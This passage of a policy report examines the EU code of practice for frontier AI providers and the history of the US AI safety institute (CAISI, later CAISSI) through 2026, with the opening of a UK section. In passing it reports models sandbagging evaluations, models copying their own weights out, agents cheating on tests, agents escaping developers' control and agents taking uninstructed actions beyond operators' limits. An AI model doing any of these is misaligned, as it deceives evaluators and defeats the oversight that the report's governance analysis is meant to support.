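Signatories mainly gain predictability. They know which documents officials expect, and the Commission promises them less paperwork and more trust. Bertuzzi said they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, which fits the rule that the Commission considers commitments under a code when it sets a fine. Signatories also belong to a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, which discusses how to apply the code consistently.

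A provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. Christoph argues that if the AI Office visibly treats signatories and non-signatories differently, more providers will have a reason to sign.

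Parliament and the Council have no vote on the code's wording, so it can change much faster than the Act. The experts who chaired the work on the safety chapter asked the Commission for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and for emergency updates in very rare cases. A future Commission could use the same freedom to accept a weaker code, though Article 55 would still bind providers.

### The framework and the four risks

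The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the official text, sets out ten commitments. The first is to write a safety and security framework explaining how the company will identify, measure and reduce systemic risks. The framework must describe the levels of risk the company recognises, the safeguards each level would require, and when the company expects its models to reach the next level.

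The company must approve its framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval, so officials should have it at least about a week before release. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think it no longer works or staff are not following it.

Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

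- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials much easier or more destructive.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion or deception.

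Signatories must also look for any other risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. Each company judges for itself whether any other risk it finds meets that definition.

For each risk, the company runs tests, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate". Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities with at least the skill of a likely attacker. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly because it detects a test. Under the chapter, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

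### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. To decide, it sets measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks, defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the current model has not reached. The signatory then adds a safety margin, because tests may miss abilities and safeguards may fail.

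If the risks are unacceptable, the company must take appropriate measures before going ahead, such as withholding the model, restricting access or recalling it. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. But the chapter does not define the tiers or how much risk is unacceptable, so two signatories could test equally capable models and reach opposite decisions.

Safeguards may include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and limiting early access to vetted users. They must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

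Companies must also protect a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft. At a minimum, they must plan for insiders and for an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the attack. The chapter counts a model that copies itself out of the company's systems as an insider threat. The chapter does not expressly require protection against hostile states, although companies must consider other attackers they expect. A model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one.

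### What the AI Office receives

The company must explain its decision in a model report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model, the test results and the safeguards, and gives a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk. It must also state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

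The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see the data behind a score, and they can ask for more samples. A company normally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

Officials may have little time to study all this before the public can use the model. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends a shorter interim report without delay. Neither the code nor the Act requires the company to get approval before release.

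Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The first is when the company searches early and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. That model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and there must be no other reason to think it more dangerous. Models that were on the market before July 2025 can serve as reference models even if they never went through the code's full assessment, as long as the company knows them well and has no reason to consider their risks unacceptable.

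The company chooses the evaluators, but they must not depend on it financially. After release, it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

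Serious incidents have separate deadlines, which run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

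A company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model contributed. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The five-day deadline appears to go beyond the Act, whose definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. However, the Act's definitions prevail over the chapter's where they conflict. If a model broke into a computer system without causing any of the harms listed in the Act, its provider could therefore argue that it had nothing to report.

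The code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses. But a company may have to reassess its framework or revise its model report after one, so the AI Office may still learn of it that way, though later.

Under the code, the public, including outside researchers, receives much less information than the AI Office. A company must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove commercially sensitive details.

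### How the text changed

The safety chapter's chairs worked on it for nine months and took comments from providers, civil society and independent experts. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), ready by March 2025, had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. The drafters included no key performance indicators, which would have given officials fixed measures for checking whether a company kept its commitments, and told readers not to expect any in the final version. They sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

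The final chapter has ten commitments, six fewer than the third draft, but some of the duties were moved rather than dropped. External evaluation, for example, had its own commitment in the third draft and became part of the rules on model testing. The third draft also had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks, but the final text includes non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture. EU law on whistleblowers still applies, but the chairs thought it left gaps and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel.

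The third draft's treatment of fundamental rights drew the strongest protest from lawmakers. Benifei and Artigas (2025), who had led the AI Act negotiations for Parliament and the Council respectively, signed a letter insisting that providers must assess and mitigate risks to fundamental rights, and urging the Commission to reject a code that did not ensure this. Fortune (2025) reported their complaint that the draft made tests for large-scale discrimination and disinformation "entirely voluntary", although the Act required them. Soon afterwards, a joint letter published by the digital rights group CDT (2025) warned that protections for fundamental rights and children remained unresolved.

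These critics won part of what they wanted. When signatories list possible systemic risks, they must now consider risks to non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes, as well as risks from child sexual abuse material. But these are not among the four specified risks that every signatory must analyse. A company can still conclude that discrimination by its model, however harmful, is not a systemic risk under the Act.

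Campaigners also objected to industry's influence. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) cited research by the Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying. The title of that research alleged that large technology companies had "privileged access". A week before the code appeared, nearly 50 European chief executives asked for a two-year halt to parts of the Act, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported.

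The US government was hostile throughout. Fortune noted in March 2025 that the Trump administration regarded the AI Act as anti-innovation and anti-American. When the Commission confirmed the code in August, the administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi, but this was too late to affect the wording.

It is hard to say which lobby obtained which change. The drafters had removed the performance indicators by March and later removed the commitment on whistleblowers, but they made the requirement to consider fundamental rights firmer. They largely kept the parts closest to catastrophic risk, including the four specified risks, the model reports and external evaluation, so if Washington wanted frontier risk dropped from the code, it did not succeed.

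### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the code. By 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. At least one small company, Accexible, was on the list in April 2026 but not in September, and the Commission gave no reason. Such changes matter little for systemic risk, because most of the smaller signatories do not build frontier models.

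xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions excessive. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any chapter and was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He had a point about scope, since Article 55 does not mention external evaluators or a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. But a voluntary code may go further than the law behind it, and a company that objects can decline to sign. Meta still has the same duties under Article 55 as other providers of the most advanced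 models.

Meta's refusal also weakens the American charge that the Commission forced companies to sign. The prospect of extra questions puts pressure on companies, but one of the largest providers accepted it. No Chinese developer, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, is on the list either. The Commission has to rely on the Act alone for the models these companies offer in the EU.

### When a signatory drops a promise

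In February 2026 Anthropic, one of the signatories, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk first published in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

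Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that pledge with two lists. The first contains safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry, but it says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to follow them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

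The company mainly argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It added that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so the political shift of 2025 contributed to the loss of a private promise too.

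The code did not oblige Anthropic to keep the pledge. A signatory needs a framework that meets the code's requirements, but this need not be the company's best-known safety policy. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that it uses to address legal requirements, including the EU's. Anthropic could therefore rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily changing its commitments under the code.

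If the change had affected its framework under the code, Anthropic would have had to record how and why it made the change, with a version number and date, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the update within five business days. It would also have had to keep the framework at the state of the art and justify its criteria for accepting risk. The new version would not have needed the AI Office's approval, and the Commission could not yet have fined the company.

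More importantly, the code bars a signatory from proceeding with a model whose systemic risks it has found unacceptable, with no general exception for cases where a rival has released something equally dangerous. The code does exempt models weaker than one that anyone can download, but only from the security commitment. Anthropic therefore remained committed to something like a pause after it had removed the pledge from its own policy.

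Anthropic decides what counts as unacceptable, so it could loosen its criteria and still keep the promise, as long as it could justify the new criteria to the AI Office. The chapter limits this freedom somewhat by requiring measurable tiers for the four specified risks. Version 3.0 would fit that requirement poorly, and would probably have needed more precise criteria to serve as a framework under the code. It dropped the old scheme of fixed safety levels and said that Anthropic could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

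Voluntary policies can also change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July 2026. If a company revised its framework under the code that often, officials would have to read each version closely to see whether small changes added up to a large one.

### Relying on the providers' word

In November 2026, the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council, where the heads of the EU's national governments meet. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories called for full enforcement of the Act and the code. They objected that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build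 the capacity to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results.

The chapter gives good grounds for this objection. The company designs the risk tiers, runs most of the tests, chooses the outside evaluators and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its interests could influence each of these judgements without anyone lying. A test that fails to draw out a dangerous ability, for example, produces a reassuring result, and an official who reads only the summary may not notice the flaw.

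Some of the chapter's rules make false or careless claims easier to detect. Officials receive random samples of test results, outside evaluators may send information directly to the AI Office, and the company must keep detailed documentation for at least ten years. An evaluator with access to the model can contradict the company in public. These rules help most when someone has the time and skill to compare the company's claims with the evidence.

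The argument for leaving so much to the providers is that the technology changes quickly. Tests written in 2025 were unlikely to suit every later model. Anthropic's experience supports this argument, since the company found the capability levels it had set in advance far more ambiguous than it expected. The code requires methods that are at least state of the art, so the required tests can improve with the science, without a new negotiation. The code also lets a company use another method if the result is equally safe or safer.

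The chapter's flexible commitments may also have made it easier for companies to sign, because they resemble what several companies already did. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched the third draft's safety measures with passages from leading companies' public documents. An article from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the final chapter as a minimum standard of practice that could influence expectations elsewhere. But if most companies test badly in the same way, a standard that follows their practice will not correct the problem.

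The argument for flexibility answers only part of the letter's objection, because it supports letting tests and thresholds vary between models but doesn't justify officials accepting a company's results unchecked. The AI Office could let Anthropic and OpenAI define their biological risk tiers differently and still repeat a sample of each company's tests. Article 92 allows this only on certain grounds, so routine checks would require the companies' cooperation. In either case, the AI Office would need specialists who can run the tests.

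## The American institute from 2023 to 2026

The United States hired government specialists to test frontier models before any law required developers to work with them, and it still had no such law at the end of 2026. The AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI and then CAISSI, depended on the companies' consent, on the Commerce Secretary and increasingly on the White House. It kept most of its written responsibilities for catastrophic risk and continued to test models, but it lost much of its independence and published less.

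### Founding and first agreements

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. For a time, the order required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests to the Commerce Department. It did so under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence.

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and to provide testing environments for research on their risks. *US AI Safety Institute*, a page on EA Crux Project's online wiki, reports an initial budget of $10 million and a consortium of more than 280 outside partners, including major AI companies.

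In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. American and British testers then evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first model the two governments had tested together.

### The renaming as CAISI

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The reporting duty ended, but the institute survived because the Commerce Department had founded it and continued to run it. The institute also kept its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February, and the remaining staff spent the spring waiting to hear what the new administration wanted.

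In late May, Axios reported that the administration planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release left its responsibilities largely unchanged, including international work. A few days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the administration dropped "safety" from the name late in the process. According to NIST (2025), the centre would stay within the agency.

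Lutnick wanted a place where people could ask whether anyone had checked a model and found it safe, but he added that "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He also complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*), although the institute had never had the power to set binding standards.

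The table compares the institute's early tasks with the list that the Commerce Department published in June 2025. SSTI and ETCentric reproduced part of that list.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Guidelines on the security of AI systems, and help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
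| Testing | Testing environments for research on emerging risks and known harms | Voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified tests for risks to national security |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not on the list |
| Foreign models | Not a stated task | Tests of rivals' models for capability, security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other agencies | A taskforce on national-security testing, from November 2024 | Joint work on tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
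| Work abroad | Cooperation on AI safety with allied institutes | Resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation, and American dominance of technical standards |

The centre no longer covered the broader social concerns, and it took on a role in the competition with China. Of the areas in the table, its foreign work changed the most, because an office founded partly to cooperate with other governments on safety was now told to oppose some of their rules. It kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

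The centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks", and NIST gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It does not list loss of control, one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU's code must assess. The wording does not exclude loss of control, but a cautious official could argue that nobody had demonstrated it.

The second renaming changed even less than the first. CAISSI's task list repeats the one from June 2025 almost word for word, with "AI" changed to "SI" following Trump's order on terminology.

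### What the centre tested and published

CAISI published at least three evaluations of Chinese models between its first renaming and its second. One published in September 2025 covered several DeepSeek models, one in May 2026 covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, and one in July 2026 covered Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Anyone can download these open-weight models, so the centre could test them without the developers' permission.

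The last of these reports, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), shows what outsiders learned from them. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. The model's overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Its safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of comparable American models. However, it appeared harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models that the centre had evaluated. The assessment also warned that anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards altogether.

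CAISI also did a substantial amount of other work for such a small office. NIST lists a joint exercise with UK AISI, a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, and an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI before agencies use it. The centre also wrote about AI agents that cheat on their tests.

The voluntary agreements matter most for unreleased American models, which the centre cannot otherwise obtain. Officials may have learned a great deal from testing these models, but little about the tests is public. In 2026, a reader could learn more from the centre about a Chinese model than about most American ones.

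### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he was out within days. Accounts of his departure differ.

*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, says that the White House asked Burns to resign days after he started the job. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

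According to Mitchell's account in the Daily Signal, Burns was still going through onboarding when the Commerce Department selected someone else. A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Around the same time, according to a report relayed by CNA, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The decision could therefore have involved both the department and the White House, in which case the two accounts conflict less than they appear to.

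Burns' replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* reported. A Commerce official said the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

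### The executive order of 2 June

By the spring of 2026, models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, which made the administration's hands-off approach harder to sustain. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. It also directs agencies to strengthen the government's own systems.

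Under the order, the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified method of measuring a frontier model's cyber abilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross that threshold. A participating developer then gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The NSA's director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

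Participation is voluntary. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly rules out using the framework to authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

If a developer chooses to take part, American officials may see its model earlier than the Commission does under the EU's code, where a full report is due only around the time of release. But the order's benchmark measures only cyber abilities. CAISI kept the work on biological and chemical weapons, and it now had less influence than the security agencies.

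The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and judge whether a model meets it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The order also gives no public definition of a covered model and does not state who qualifies as a trusted partner. The article proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

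That remedy would take some extra time, but the proposed centres already have secure facilities and government contracts, and they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The proposal would therefore improve the checks without making public any details that could help an attacker.

### The order to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the order. The centre continued to evaluate models internally and coordinate with other agencies. White House officials had also made it take down an announcement in May that it would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company.

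People inside the administration disagreed about the halt. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI already did, and resented Cairncross's growing influence. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies contributed to the president's agenda and worked closely together.

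OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Companies already knew the centre's testers, while analysts told the Journal that security officials might judge a model risky and delay its release. OpenAI may therefore have supported the centre both because it respected the testers' skill and because it preferred a tester that could not stop a launch.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected to the halt in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and accepted the need to protect critical infrastructure. But he argued that published findings help later researchers and warn businesses about flaws in Chinese models, and he asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

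The halt was partial, since the GLM-5.2 assessment came out on 17 July. Officials may have made an exception because reporting a Chinese model's weaknesses served the administration's aims. Congress was still asking in August why the reports had stopped, and the Associated Press wrote in November that the centre no longer published its research.

Officials can easily justify keeping some results secret. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a power grid would help criminals, and a developer may need time to fix a flaw. But officials could delay or edit a report and still publish its main conclusions. The centre's July assessment, for example, compared a model's cyber abilities with those of rival models without giving instructions for an attack.

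### A hidden framework and a voluntary accord

The White House completed the framework for testing frontier models in August. By 10 September it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell what participating companies had agreed to do, or whether they were doing it.

The government was nevertheless testing new models and using its position to get them first. In September, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official called this the policy for every new frontier model and said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic appeared to comply, which suggests that a White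 House request can carry considerable weight even under a voluntary arrangement.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It followed a summer in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that it has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". He had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

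An outside auditor could find problems that a company's own staff had missed or played down, and a board committee would make it harder for directors to claim ignorance. These measures resemble parts of the EU's code. But unlike the code, the accord has no binding duty behind it, and by November the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies kept their promises.

The accord also left the centre's role unclear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what part government testing plays if the largest companies are to run their own evaluations or hire outsiders. The companies can limit an outside evaluator's access or end the arrangement. A government tester without legal powers has some of the same weaknesses, but it does not depend on the developer for income.

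### Closer to the White House

According to the October report relayed by CNA, the three senior CAISSI officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

This reason is somewhat persuasive. The June order had divided responsibility for testing among the Treasury and two security agencies. Officials assessing cyberattacks also need classified intelligence that a small standards office may lack. Closer ties could also help the centre get its findings directly to people able to act on them.

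The new arrangement lost one of its two leaders almost immediately. In November, Trump dismissed Cairncross and made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, acting national cyber director, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump names Jay Clayton acting national cyber director* reported. Clayton already led the Super Intelligence Force, a group Trump had formed in October to coordinate federal work on AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* lists among the group's members the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which was examining several AI companies.

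Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that these appointments frame model safety as a matter of national security that needs secrecy and executive discretion. In his view, this framing overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. There is no public example of the White House changing one of the centre's test results, but the centre publishes little, so outsiders would have few chances to notice a change.

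The centre can coordinate with the security agencies and still publish guidance. In October the centre, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises companies to monitor their agents, secure the monitoring, preserve evidence and verify containment before restarting an agent after an incident. It also asks them to notify the government, affected parties and the public. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the advice draws partly on the centre's experience of testing frontier models and their safeguards.

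The guidance covers agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take and thereby breach their operators' limits. This brings the centre's work close to the subject of loss of control, despite the gap in its list of examples. The definition does not depend on the resulting harm, so it can include near misses that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out. In this respect the American guidance is better designed than the European law, but companies can ignore it without penalty.

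### Attempts to give the centre a statute

On 25 June 2026, when the publication halt was already in the news, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law. The bill, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename the body again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

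Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for 2026. The bill would not by itself double that budget, because it would only authorise up to $20 million, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities and proposed $100 million instead. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right amount, and also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on hiring technical experts. If the American budget is one-eighth of UK AISI's, $20 million would bring it to about a quarter, and $100 million would put it ahead.

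The unanimous vote shows that the centre had support in both parties even while the White House was restricting it. Going by Lewis' findings, a statute might make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself oblige any company to give it a model to test.

On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to give the NSA access to certain powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The same duty would apply after substantial modifications. The models would be reviewed for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

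The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension. In general, a developer could release the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed agency could not block a model by failing to finish its review.

The bill is stricter than the AI Act on this point, because the Act does not require approval before release. But it covers fewer risks than the EU's rules, which extend to loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The bill assigns the reviews to the NSA and the regulations to the Commerce Department, so even a binding system might leave CAISSI in a supporting role.

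Obernolte also worked with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, on a wider proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Their draft would have given the centre a basis in statute, set safety rules for frontier models, and overridden many state AI laws.

### After the midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice of candidate, which gives the new majority a reason to act.

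Trump, however, will still be president. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans there. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and the Democrats would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill for mandatory reviews would contradict the policy in Trump's June order, so a veto seems quite possible. A bill that merely put the centre into law should win Republican votes more easily, since the committee was unanimous in June.

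Any bill the old Congress does not pass before the new one meets in January 2027 has to start again. The incoming majority had not decided who would lead on AI, and some future committee chairs were lobbying against a special panel that might take over their subjects. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

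Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. The new version would expand safety incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him, which would lose the Republican support that had got his narrower bill through committee.

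## The British institute from 2023 to 2026

British ministers promised a law on the most powerful AI models in 2024 but had introduced none by late November 2026. UK AISI still did well. It outlasted the government that founded it, kept publishing awkward findings about American models, and won a promise of another £120 million. If work on frontier risk needs a statute to last, the institute's record should show where the lack of one did harm.

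### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as a taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. By that autumn it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November ministers turned it into the AI Safety Institute. A government witness told a House of Lords committee, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament, that the taskforce and the Bletchley Park summit had taken so much effort that officials had talked mainly about safety. The witness wished they had given innovation equal emphasis. The government was already drawn towards growth under the Conservatives, well before the Paris summit.

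The institute's main job is to test new models for dangerous capabilities before and after release, according to Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. Developers decide whether to release their models. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the institute said early on that it would not call any system "safe" or take responsibility for a release.

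At Bletchley, developers had agreed to submit new models, but Politico reported within months that the institute could not get some of them before release. This worried the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, according to Computer Weekly. In May 2024 the committee's Conservative chair, Greg Clark, asked the next government to name any developer that held back its models, in remarks carried by WiredGov. The committee also wanted the institute to publish a list of the models it had tested, with a summary of the results and any changes it had requested.

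Naming a company costs nothing and needs no law, but it works only on a company that minds its reputation in Britain.

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute, which was eight months old and had no statutory basis. Going by Lewis' American figures, the change of party should have put it at risk. Labour's manifesto had gone further than the Conservatives, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech in July made a similar commitment.

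### What changed in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. The table compares the risks the government listed when it launched the institute with those in its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, from November 2023 | AI Security Institute, from February 2025 |
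|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber risks | Included | Included, and now the leading examples |
| Loss of human control | Included, as an unlikely but extreme risk | Not mentioned in the announcement, though the work continued |
| Bias and misinformation | Included, as harms to society | Bias and freedom of speech expressly excluded |
| Crime | No dedicated team | A criminal misuse team with the Home Office, covering child sexual abuse images among other crimes |
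| National security | Part of the work | A partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, and closer ties to the National Cyber Security Centre |

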